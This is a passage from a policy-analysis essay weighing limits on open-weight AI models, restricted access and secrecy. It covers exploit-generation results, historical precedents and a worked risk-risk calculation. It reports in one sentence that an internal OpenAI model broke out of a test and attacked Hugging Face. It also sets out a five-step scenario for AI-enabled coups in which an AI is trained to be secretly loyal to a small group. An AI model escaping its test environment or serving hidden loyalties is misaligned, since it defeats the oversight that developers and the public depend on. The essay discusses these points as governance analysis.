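6. State the assumptions. The analysis assumed that defenders would keep the better tools and spend money on using them, and that stronger models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low. But when they applied the same method to sexual images of real people made without consent, they found a considerable marginal risk, because open image models had made such pictures much easier to produce and the pictures had already harmed people. They also found that six of the seven earlier studies of misuse they checked had left out part of the analysis.

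The answer to the fourth step has since changed for software flaws. On 29 October 2026 the research group Epoch AI reported an experiment with GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. *Open-weight models* describes how the model turned security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 per release. A published fix can show an attacker where the flaw was, so defenders are safe only once the update reaches their machines. The experiment does not measure how many attackers have done this, but showing that they could is enough to make the 2024 verdict out of date.

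The result also depends on what an analyst compares the model with. A new open model may add a lot to the tools of 2020 but little to an open model published last month. If analysts compare each release only with the one before it, twenty small increases can each look harmless but add up to a large one. The previous release is the right comparison for a decision about a single model, but for a lasting policy, the analyst should compare a future in which developers keep publishing with one in which they stop. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with what is already available.

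Kapoor and colleagues admit that their method cannot determine whether a model should be released, because it does not weigh the benefits of openness or cover dangers nobody has thought of. The method helps estimate the reduction in expected loss in the formula for actions, but the analyst still has to estimate the harm of the limit separately.

### How much delay a limit buys

Dangerous abilities become cheaper to reproduce over time, so a limit on open weights mostly delays their spread. The current gap between closed and open models gives a rough idea of how much time is available.

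On 16 October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, the best open model on its hacking tests, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. A second analysis, *How far behind is open-source AI?*, compares each open model with the earliest closed model that reached the same score, and finds a much smaller gap. The best open model it covers, GLM-5.2, was 3.4 months behind.

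The two figures probably differ mainly because they measure different abilities. Epoch AI tested only hacking, while the second analysis used an index of general ability from the company Artificial Analysis. Epoch AI's own estimate of the overall gap, four months in May, was also well below its figure for hacking. The UK government's AI Security Institute got a result close to Epoch AI's. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates the gap for hacking at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

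The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of eight to ten months on tests with private questions but four to six months on public ones. Developers can train a model on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so public tests may make open models look closer to the frontier than they are. Timing also affects the gap, which narrows suddenly when a strong open model appears and then widens until the next one. The smaller figure is for GLM-5.2, while Epoch AI's is for its successor.

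Epoch AI's figure is better for an estimate about hacking. But neither figure measures the benefit of a limit, because the gap exists without one. An estimate should credit a limit only with the months it adds to that gap.

The value of those months depends on how many flaws defenders repair in them. Suppose, with invented figures, that hospital computers contain 1,000 serious flaws, that defenders using a closed model repair 100 a month, and that attackers exploit the remaining flaws once an open model can find them. If the open model arrives after three months, 700 flaws remain. If a limit delays it by another three months, 400 remain, so the limit has prevented attackers from exploiting 300 flaws. But if the hospitals repair nothing, attackers exploit all 1,000 in either case, and the limit only postpones the damage.

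Some defenders also use open models, because the models are cheap or because the defender, such as a hospital, does not want to send its code to an outside company. If the limit cut the rate of repair to 60 flaws a month, 640 would remain after six months and the benefit would fall from 300 flaws to 60, and at 50 a month there would be no benefit.

### If Chinese developers keep publishing

The leading open models for hacking, such as GLM-5.3, are Chinese. Suppose the best Chinese open model is three months behind the closed frontier and the best American one is six months behind. If only the United States banned its developers from publishing model weights, attackers could still download the better Chinese model, so the ban would not delay them. A ban by China alone would delay them by about three months, because they would have to use the American model.

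The design of the limit therefore matters as much as its strictness.

| Limit | Effect on attackers | Main losers |
|---|---|---|
| US ban on publishing capable models | Very little while better Chinese models are available | US developers and the people who build on their models |
| US ban on businesses using Chinese models | Almost none, because criminals would ignore it | US companies that want cheap models |
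| Mandatory tests before the most capable models are released | Can stop a dangerous release if the developer is within reach of the law | Developers whose models fail, and their users |
| US–Chinese agreement on the most dangerous models | Probably the longest delay | Anyone who would have used those models |

China may stop releasing its best AI models openly. *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes a meeting at which China's Commerce Ministry and three leading developers discussed curbs on foreign access to the most advanced models, including a bar on public release. On 16 October Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The controls would cover deploying restricted models abroad but not access through a developer's online interface, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports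 amid US rivalry* (2026).

Six days later, an account affiliated with Chinese state media said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to publish models and license them abroad (ChinaTechNews, *China won't stop its AI from going global*, 2026). So the government seems to want to oversee releases rather than stop them. In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, Cheung and Wang (2026) expect it to let developers publish basic models freely, but to review the security of frontier models and keep the most sensitive ones inside the country. They also think that open releases help China make up for its shortage of computing power, which gives it a reason to keep allowing them.

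An analyst can include this uncertainty in the estimate. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that China stops publishing its best models within a year, and that a US ban would add four months of delay if it does. The expected gain from the US ban is 1.2 months. The estimate would be higher if the US ban made a Chinese ban more likely, and lower if Chinese developers saw a chance to win the customers that American developers had left behind.

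### What attackers can do with open models

In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was increasing the speed, scale and sophistication of cyberattacks. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) says the agencies seem to believe that nobody can restrict powerful hacking abilities to well-meaning users any longer. That may be true of abilities that are already public, but limits on open-weight models could still delay the spread of newer, more dangerous abilities.

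The warning concerns AI in general, so an analyst cannot tell from it how many attacks depend on open weights. Some attackers might continue with closed models if open ones disappeared. A new law also could not remove models that attackers have already downloaded. Faster security updates would do more against those models than a ban on the next release.

However, updates take time, and defenders have less and less time to make them. The AI Security Institute warned of this when it found that open models were closing the gap with closed ones in hacking, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The institute also found that open models were much cheaper to run.

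These warnings apply only to hacking. The case for delay is stronger for a model that could help make a pandemic virus. Its misuse may be less likely, but a vaccine takes far longer to deliver than a software fix.

### What people would lose

Open models help keep prices down. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, says cheaper models can handle many routine tasks for as little as a fiftieth of the price of a frontier model. Developers also sell small closed models, so a limit on open ones would not multiply every company's bill by fifty. A customer would lose the difference in price between an open model and the cheapest closed model that can do the job, plus any increase in closed models' prices once their developers face less competition.

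Kapoor and colleagues expect open models to increase competition mostly among the businesses that build products on them. They expect little effect on the chip market, and training a large model remains expensive whether or not its developer publishes it. A limit on open weights would therefore harm the makers of AI applications more clearly than it would protect the makers of frontier models.

OpenAI's Dean Ball claims that open-weight models are "inherently decelerationist" because companies invest less in frontier models when competitors give theirs away, but Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) disputes this. If Ball is right, limits on open weights would increase investment in frontier models. An economist might count that as a benefit, but someone who fears losing control of a superintelligence should count it as a harm, because it would speed up the race.

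Limits on open-weight models would leave safety researchers with fewer models to study. Researchers need a model's weights to study how it works inside, and they need the same model to remain available if they want to repeat an experiment later. Developers of closed models often retire them, and the safety filters on those models can make some studies impossible. But researchers can learn a lot from models that are already public, and some questions can't be answered without the training data, which developers of open models rarely publish. A limit on only the newest models would mainly harm research into abilities that older models lack.

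Outside the United States and China, the largest harm may be a loss of national autonomy. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of government-backed AI projects in other countries. Of the 40 language-model projects that disclose how they were built, 23 are based at least partly on an existing open model. The US export order that took Anthropic's models offline in June showed these governments that they could lose access to models a foreign company runs for them. According to a Lawfare article, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised it as a model any business could download and run on its own hardware.

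Relying on Chinese weights has its own dangers. Another article on Lawfare compares them with the subsidised telecoms equipment that Chinese companies supplied to poorer countries, which then found it hard to change supplier. The comparison has limits, because Beijing could withhold the next version of a model but could not stop a country from using one it had already downloaded. Because downloaded weights can be used indefinitely, they are dependable for a small country but also dangerous in criminal hands.

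Dissidents benefit from the same property. A journalist in a police state who asks a hosted model for help leaves a record on somebody else's computer, and the government may block the service. An open model on the journalist's own machine sends nothing out. The Atlantic Council makes the same point about Chinese models. Regulators in Germany and Italy acted against DeepSeek's app because it sent users' data to China, but people who run the model themselves avoid that problem.

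The loss to people who use AI in secret is the hardest to estimate, since they do not answer surveys, but model size helps narrow the estimate. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July, has 2.8 trillion parameters and would need more than a terabyte of memory even in compressed form, far too much for a dissident's laptop. A limit on models of that size would therefore take little from such people at first, but they would lose more later. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware match the frontier within a year or less, and a long ban could stop those models from appearing. The secret police can use open models too, though states can often build or buy models that journalists can't.

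### The American dispute of July 2026

The dispute began with reports that US officials might restrict Chinese open models. According to Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, some officials wanted to retaliate for alleged distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Technology companies responded with a public letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, dated 24 July 2026 and hosted on Microsoft's website.

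The letter argues that open weights widen access to AI, strengthen competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier. It concedes that they carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control and modified versions are difficult to trace. But it rejects prohibition, arguing that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', that outside researchers can find and fix faults in an open model, and that closed models create a few single points of failure. It asks policymakers to avoid premature restrictions, to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, and not to treat all distillation as theft.

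Most of the signatories have money at stake. Nvidia, AMD and Intel sell chips to anyone who wants to run a model. Amazon, Microsoft and CoreWeave rent out computers, and Hugging Face, Together AI and Fireworks AI host open models. Meta and Mistral publish their own. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator invest in start-ups that build on them. Companies such as Uber and Spotify would like to pay less for AI. A few signatories, including EleutherAI and the Linux Foundation, are nonprofits. OpenAI and Google, which signed late, have less obvious reasons to support the letter because they earn money from closed models, though Google also publishes the open Gemma models and sells cloud computing.

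Anthropic set out a separate position a few days later in a statement by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He writes that the company has never advocated a ban on open weights and that open models without dangerous abilities are a public good. He argues that banning US businesses from using open models would not stop misuse, because criminals are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses. He asks instead for tighter controls on chips, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

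Amodei agrees with the letter about access, competition and customers' control. He disagrees that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop or helps defenders more than attackers. His example is biology, where he fears that a capable model could help someone weaponise a virus quickly while a defence would take years.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in closed models, and it would also gain from controls on chips and distillation, which would slow some of its competitors. Its proposal to give open and closed models the same tests could also be harder on open models. A closed model that gives dangerous answers may pass once its developer adds a filter, but users of an open model can remove the filter, so its developer might have to remove the dangerous knowledge from the model itself to pass. In effect, the test would ban that model. That may be the right outcome, but an analyst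 should count the harm of preventing such releases.

Nobody in this exchange defends a ban on all open weights. The participants disagree about whether a widely shared ability helps attackers or defenders more. That question can be answered with evidence, but the answer may differ between hacking and biology, so it needs to be tested for each ability, whatever the companies stand to gain.

The letter warns that restrictions could drive innovation overseas, which assumes that foreign developers would stay open. Beijing's draft controls have since made that less certain. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, an October essay by Vivek Chilukuri, treats them as a possible turn away from China's long support for open models. If Chinese developers did stop publishing their best models, American open models would become more valuable to other countries and would also be the best ones available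 to attackers. A US limit would then do more harm, but it would also delay attackers longer.

### The encryption controls of the 1990s

Opponents of limits often cite an earlier American attempt to restrict software. Until the 1990s, US law treated strong encryption as a munition, so companies needed a licence to export it. Encryption scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can understand them. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread abroad. Federal investigators spent three years considering whether he had broken the export rules and dropped the case in 1996.

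Meanwhile, American companies sold weaker versions of their products overseas. Some used 40-bit keys, which have about a trillion possible values. In 1995 a French student broke one of these keys in about a week using idle computers. The export rules kept harming people's security even after the government relaxed most of them in 2000. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak encryption and that attackers could trick browsers into using it.

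The encryption precedent fits open weights well. Encryption software and model weights are both files that anyone can copy, foreign suppliers can replace American ones, and nobody can recall what is already public. US officials have also reached similar compromises for both. The rules of 2000 lifted most controls on encryption code that its authors had made public. A US export rule of January 2025, which the Trump administration later dropped, covered some closed models but exempted published weights, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes.

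The comparison with PGP is weaker on supply. One programmer could write PGP at home, while a frontier model takes a huge number of advanced chips, which only a few companies can make. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints, even though developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. Such controls are more promising for chips than for downloads.

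Encryption and AI models also pose different dangers. Encryption can hide a criminal's messages from the police, but it cannot find a flaw in a hospital's computers or help to design a pathogen. Its main use is to protect people, so weakening it harmed the public directly. People can use AI models for attack as well as defence, and each generation can do more than the last. Encryption spread without a catastrophe, but for these reasons that is weak evidence that powerful open models would also spread without one.

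The precedent is more useful for designing a limit. The 40-bit rule protected people less each year because computers got faster while the number stayed the same. A limit on open weights set at a fixed amount of training computation would become outdated for a different reason, because developers would learn to build dangerous models with less computation. A limit based on tests of what a model can do would stay useful longer, and an expiry date would force officials to check whether the limit was still gaining any time.

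## Estimating the harms of secrecy and restricted access

A developer that keeps a model's weights private still has to decide who may use the model and how much to publish about its dangers. Officials make similar choices when they classify information. These practices hide different things from different people, so an analyst should estimate their harms separately.

| Practice | Who can still see | Who loses sight of what |
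|---|---|---|
| Withholding a model from the public | The developer's staff | The public cannot see how capable the best systems are or how fast they are improving |
| Limiting a model to chosen defenders | The developer and its partners | Other organisations cannot see the flaws that the model would find in their software |
| Redacting safety evidence | The developer and any assessor it admits | Outside scientists, competitors and voters see a conclusion without much of the evidence for it |
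| State classification | Officials with security clearance | The public, and often courts and legislators, may not know what the government has decided or why |

Withholding a model can mislead people about the pace of progress. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue that AI had made one jump with Mythos and otherwise improved at its usual rate. Including Anthropic's recent internal models raised the estimated rate of progress from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times the earlier rate. People who cannot see those models may expect a dangerous ability to arrive later than it does, and so prepare too late.

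### Project Glasswing

In early April 2026 Anthropic gave only about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

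Within about two months the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company then added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It expected many other developers to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards, and wanted defenders to use that time. Willison, an independent developer, had supported the restriction on the day Anthropic announced it, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

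Restricted access harms defenders outside the programme. Anthropic thinks that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will probably need tools this capable, but in June about 200 organisations had this one. The loss is smaller than those numbers suggest, because a company that repairs a widely used program protects everyone who installs the update. Anthropic estimates that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people.

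Wider access would also have helped less than one would expect from the number of flaws. Anthropic reports that checking, disclosing and repairing flaws is now slower than finding them. An analyst should therefore count the harm of exclusion mainly for organisations that had the staff to repair the flaws the model would have found.

Anthropic did not keep full control over who had access. CISA, the US cyberdefence agency, got full access only in June, about two months after the launch, according to *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026). *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reported that after that month's export order, two security suppliers, Dragos and Cisco, kept their access to the preview, while ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, lost its access. Parts of the National Security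 Agency (NSA) also lost access to Mythos 5 when the White House imposed limits, according to *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026). A programme designed to favour defenders can therefore exclude some of them for reasons unrelated to defence.

### METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic

Redaction mainly harms people who want to judge a danger, whether or not they use the model. In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. If AI systems help build their successors, models may improve faster than people can check them.

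*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and read internal data on training, staffing and test scores. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration.

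Anthropic had the right to redact any information that was not already public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the confidential details could help competitors make faster progress.

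That concern is reasonable, because a competitor who learned which training methods worked best could copy them, which would speed up the race to build more powerful AI. But the same redactions protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and readers cannot tell how many of them the company would have made for that reason alone.

The published evidence is inconclusive. METR relied publicly on an index of test scores, which it estimates has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, so the scores are consistent with almost no acceleration. METR's staff had further evidence, but they acknowledge that much of it had several plausible interpretations, so outside experts might have read it differently. As Mowshowitz points out, Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which bears on whether the acceleration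 will continue.

About six weeks earlier, Ajeya Cotra of METR had described the harms of such gaps in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Cotra argues that competitors learn about each other's safety methods mainly from public documents, because sharing them privately is socially and legally difficult. A redaction that stops a competitor from copying a training method may therefore also stop it from copying a safety measure. Cotra adds that published evidence brings in outside scientists, who could be harmed by a catastrophe but have less to gain than company staff from moving fast. It also lets people judge whether an evaluator is competent and whether it is too friendly to the company.

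An assessor inside the company can reduce this loss. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had significantly sped up its research but had not doubled its pace. The private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was a speed-up of just below 2 times, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low, though it considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR read both versions and calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

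METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Someone who read only the public report would have had little reason to suspect this.

How much an assessor can tell the public depends on the terms of its access. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether the findings depended on that evidence. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic had more power over an October review of another part of the August report. According to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), Anthropic could have vetoed that review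 entirely, though it removed nothing.

Heavy redaction can also be avoided. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their best internal models so it could study misaligned agents. The companies redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the report. Evidence about misbehaving agents is probably less useful to a competitor than evidence about how to train models faster.

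Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes METR's new access as similar to an employee's and names SecureBio and Accenture as further evaluators. A second team would help most if it read the same ambiguous evidence as METR and reached its own conclusion. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic and see the full report. If legislators kept the report confidential, they could examine the reason for each redaction without competitors learning what was redacted.

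### What secrecy cost inventors and biologists

During the Second World War, the US Patent and Trademark Office ordered inventors to keep more than 11,000 patent applications secret, about one in 25. The inventions included radar, cryptography and synthetic materials. Anyone who disclosed one risked up to two years in prison, and there was no appeal. The government lifted most of the orders together on 30 November 1945, which made it possible to study their effects.

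In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross (2022) matched the secrecy orders to a database of nearly 2.5 million patents granted between 1920 and 1979. Firms that received many orders moved their patenting into other fields, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. Some stopped patenting for a while. Large firms were less affected, and Gross suggests that incumbents could benefit if secrecy holds back their rivals.

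Long secrecy also reduced later invention. Most of the orders ended on the same day, so an application from 1940 could have been secret for five years but one from 1945 for only months. Secret patents filed in 1945 received 15 per cent more citations than those filed in 1940, according to ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2019), which summarises an earlier version of the study. Gross attributes the 1940 patents' lower count to follow-on inventions that nobody made.

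The policy also seems to have achieved its purpose of keeping military technology from the enemy. Gross took new technical terms from the titles of secret patents and looked for them in other patents and the wider literature. The terms rarely appeared there before the war ended. An analyst who counts the lost inventions as a harm of secrecy should therefore count this benefit too.

Under the wartime procedure, one of four reviewing agencies could trigger a secrecy order, but all four had to agree to end it early. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 added a right of appeal and made each order lapse after a year unless an agency renewed it. Between 2005 and 2015, the patent office issued orders on 1,171 of 5.8 million applications, about one in 5,000. A law on classifying AI research could include the same expiry rule and right of appeal.

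Rules on dangerous pathogens restricted access to the organisms without making research results secret. *The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress* describes how, after the terrorist attacks of 2001, Congress limited who could hold organisms such as the anthrax bacterium, and government agencies added stricter rules. *Pathogen Security* reports that Casadevall and Relman warned that such rules could leave people more vulnerable by hindering work on vaccines and treatments.

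Dias and colleagues (2010) tested for such effects in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on Select Agent Research in the United States*. They compared papers on anthrax and Ebola from before and after the rules, using research on the bacterium *Klebsiella pneumoniae* as a control. The number of papers and authors grew, more organisations worked together, and research did not become concentrated in a few institutions. But more authors left the field, and each paper cost roughly two to five times as much in US research funding.

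The rules probably caused only part of that increase. Funding for biodefence also rose sharply after the 2001 attacks, and a new laboratory may spend money for years before it publishes anything. The control cannot fully correct for this because *Klebsiella* research did not receive the same surge of money.

The two cases suggest that the details of a restriction affect how much it concentrates research. The secrecy orders, which prevented inventors from publishing or selling their work, harmed large firms least. The pathogen rules came with generous funding and let scientists publish, and a wide range of institutions stayed in the field. A restriction on access to AI models would do less harm if outside researchers could still read the results and get help paying to comply.

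### What secrecy can protect

Physicists began keeping atomic research secret before the government did. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) describes how Leo Szilard reportedly led an effort to withhold results that might have helped Nazi Germany build a bomb. German scientists ignored graphite, a material that can slow neutrons in a reactor, and relied on heavy water, which was much harder to obtain. Publishing the American work on graphite might have corrected their mistake. But scientists had already published the discovery of fission, so secrecy could protect only the later steps.

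There is a strong case for keeping model weights secret. A thief who copies them gets the result of a very expensive training run and can misuse it as freely as anyone who downloads an open model. A company can limit which employees and computers have access to the weights while still publishing what the model can do. The case is also strong for detailed instructions for making a deadly virus, because few people have a legitimate use for them.

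Secrecy about training methods is harder to judge. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes restricting some AI research because new methods could greatly reduce the computing power needed for a dangerous model, which would weaken any control on chips. But the same methods make useful AI cheaper, and researchers elsewhere may discover them independently, in which case secrecy would only delay their spread.

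Every outsider who receives secrets becomes another target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in March and used up its credits for public AI models. In May, attackers tried and failed to get internal data through a part of its system that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes neither attack reached sensitive information, but increased its spending on security. Companies could reduce the risk of theft by letting assessors read the most sensitive evidence on company computers instead of taking copies away.

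### How secrecy could help a small group seize power

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, describe how a few people, or even one, could use advanced AI to take over a country. Leaders who attempt a coup have usually needed soldiers to obey them and officials to keep working. Those people can refuse, warn others or change sides. AI systems that do the same work could remove this check. Secrecy would help at several points:

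1. A company or government project builds AI that surpasses people at hacking, military planning and weapons design. It keeps the system secret, so legislators, courts and rival organisations do not know that they need to prepare.
2. A few leaders get exclusive use of the best system, perhaps in a version without the usual safeguards. Most employees know only about their own part of the project, so they cannot see what the leaders are doing with it.
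3. The leaders direct the system to serve them, or train it to be secretly loyal to them. Outside experts cannot look for hidden loyalties in a model they are not allowed to examine.
4. The army and civil service adopt AI systems that the leaders control, and need fewer people who might refuse an illegal order.
5. The leaders use the systems to seize power, and people who could have stopped them find out too late.

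An analyst can estimate how much secrecy adds to this risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of a project's leaders attempting a coup is 2 per cent. Attempts that outsiders notice in time fail, and a quarter of the others succeed. If outsiders would miss 20 per cent of attempts under open reporting, the chance of a successful coup is 0.1 per cent. If secrecy raises the share they miss to 60 per cent, the chance is 0.3 per cent. The countervailing harm of secrecy is the extra 0.2 percentage points multiplied by the loss from a coup.

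Good security also prevents some coups, because without it a plotter could steal a model or tamper with its training. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend protecting the weights strongly while being open about what the models can do and how their owners use them. They also want several independent organisations to have access to the most capable systems, and independent experts to test those systems for secret loyalties.

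Forethought, the research organisation that published the paper, studies how to prepare for AI far more capable than people. The warning therefore comes from people who take catastrophic risk seriously. Like Howard's warning about licensing, it assumes that AI will become very powerful.

### Security measures that distribute power

AI policy writer Anton Leicht expects the US government to take more control of frontier AI whatever its critics say, because the security risks are real and officials will not ignore them. Leicht's *Locked Down* (2026) proposes measures that divide the power among more institutions, rather than opposing every security measure.

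Leicht worries that classification reinforces itself. Once the important information is secret, intelligence agencies can argue that only they know enough to make policy, and people without clearance cannot show that the agencies are wrong. He would protect whistleblowers in government and AI companies, and keep civilian agencies involved so that Congress can still oversee decisions. He also suggests a body like the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents and can compel people to provide evidence but cannot regulate an industry.

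Leicht wants Congress to pass a modest law soon, preferably the FRONTIER Act, before an emergency. Laws written in a crisis often give more power to the president, and he cites the PATRIOT Act as an example. Waiting might produce a better bill, but he thinks officials would gain too much control in the meantime.

Leicht puts much of his hope in independent evaluators. If they become better than the NSA at testing models, the government will find it harder to argue that intelligence agencies must do the work. He points to the investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research after an internal OpenAI model broke out of a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

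Expertise alone would not give evaluators enough independence, since METR had extensive access to Anthropic and still could not publish most of its best evidence. A law could give evaluators the right to brief a congressional committee on everything they had seen. METR's team at Anthropic was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, so a committee with a few cleared staff would add little to the number of people who could leak secrets. Leicht concedes that his proposals would not stop a government determined to take control. He expects them to work better on officials who feel they must act but would prefer not to run AI policy themselves.

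## Combining the estimates: a worked example

A government choosing between remedies has to weigh the danger each one reduces against any danger it creates. Policy analysts call this risk–risk analysis. *Risk Versus Risk* (Graham and Wiener, 1995) develops it through nine case studies, including oestrogen therapy for the menopause and licences for elderly drivers.

Airbags are a simple example. *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management* (Wiener, 1998) cites US government figures from 1997. Driver-side airbags had saved 1,500 lives and killed 19 drivers, while passenger-side airbags had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children. Death in a crash is the target risk, and death from the airbag is the countervailing risk. A weaker airbag would kill fewer children but save fewer adults. A "smart" airbag might reduce both risks, and Wiener calls such an improvement "risk-superior".

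Only the harm a remedy adds counts against it. Workers who strip asbestos from a building may get hurt, but they would have faced some danger in another job, so Wiener counts only the difference.

Wiener also keeps side effects separate from costs. A measure that saves money can still have a side effect, as when energy-saving work on a house traps polluted air indoors. Some economists use the name "risk–risk analysis" for a different calculation, which estimates how many people die because a regulation makes them poorer. Wiener objects that this only restates the regulation's cost in lives. Anyone who counts a licence's compliance bill as a cost and then adds the deaths from lost income has counted the bill twice.

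### Two dangers and three measures

The figures below are inventions that keep the arithmetic simple, not estimates of any real AI risk.

Danger A is mass-casualty misuse, such as a terrorist attack with a pathogen that AI helped to design. Under present policy, it has a 2 per cent chance of happening in the next ten years and would do 1,000 units of harm. Danger B is entrenched concentration of power, in which a few companies or officials gain control over AI that nobody can later take from them. It has a 30 per cent chance of happening in the same period and would do 40 units of harm.

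A: 2% × 1,000 = 20

B: 30% × 40 = 12

A therefore comes first in the danger ranking. The government is considering three measures. The competition measure might be a rule that lets customers switch easily between AI suppliers.

| Measure | Effect on A | Effect on B | Direct cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Falls by a quarter (gain of 5) | Probability rises from 30% to 45% (harm of 6) | 1 | −2 |
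| Resilience | Falls by 15% (gain of 3) | None | 1 | +2 |
| Competition measure | None | Falls by a fifth (gain of 2.4) | 1 | +1.4 |

In the action ranking, resilience comes first and licensing comes last, below doing nothing. The problem ranking scores each danger by the best action against it, which gives 2 for A and 1.4 for B. So A leads both the danger and problem rankings, even though licensing, a remedy for A, is the worst action.

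A critic can rank A below B only by pairing A with licensing, which scores −2 against B's 1.4. This compares the worst remedy for A with the best remedy for B. Someone who wanted the opposite ranking could pair B with a law that forces developers to publish the weights of every model. If the law cost 1 unit, halved B and raised the probability of A from 2 to 3 per cent, it would gain 6 units and lose 11, but few people would conclude from this that concentrated power is a minor danger.

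### When the order of the dangers changes

If the government adopts licensing anyway, A falls to 15 and B rises to 18, so B now leads the danger ranking. Both this ranking and the earlier one are correct, because each applies to a different policy.

Licensing also changes the value of the other measures. The competition measure removes a fifth of B, which is now 3.6 units instead of 2.4, so its net value is 2.6 units. It would also reduce the harm from licensing. With the competition measure in force, licensing raises B by 4.8 units (from 9.6 to 14.4) instead of 6, and its net loss shrinks from 2 units to 0.8. Licensing is still not worth adding, but a fair test of it has to include the safeguards that would be adopted with it.

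Very large losses complicate this calculation. The American Economic Association describes work by Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck, who argue that conventional cost-benefit analysis can fail for global disasters. How much people will pay to avoid one disaster depends on how much risk they bear from the others. A government facing several such dangers should therefore compare packages of measures, because the value of each measure depends on the others.

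Real forecasts also depend on policy. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters to estimate the risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The experts' median estimate was 0.3 per cent a year, rising to 1.5 per cent if language models had reached certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. With mandatory screening of DNA orders and safeguards on the models, the experts' forecasts fell back close to 0.3 per cent, according to *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*.

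A ranking that used the 1.5 per cent figure would therefore describe a world with capable models and weak defences. The period also matters, because a constant annual risk of 1.5 per cent would come to about 14 per cent over ten years.

### How likely the danger has to be

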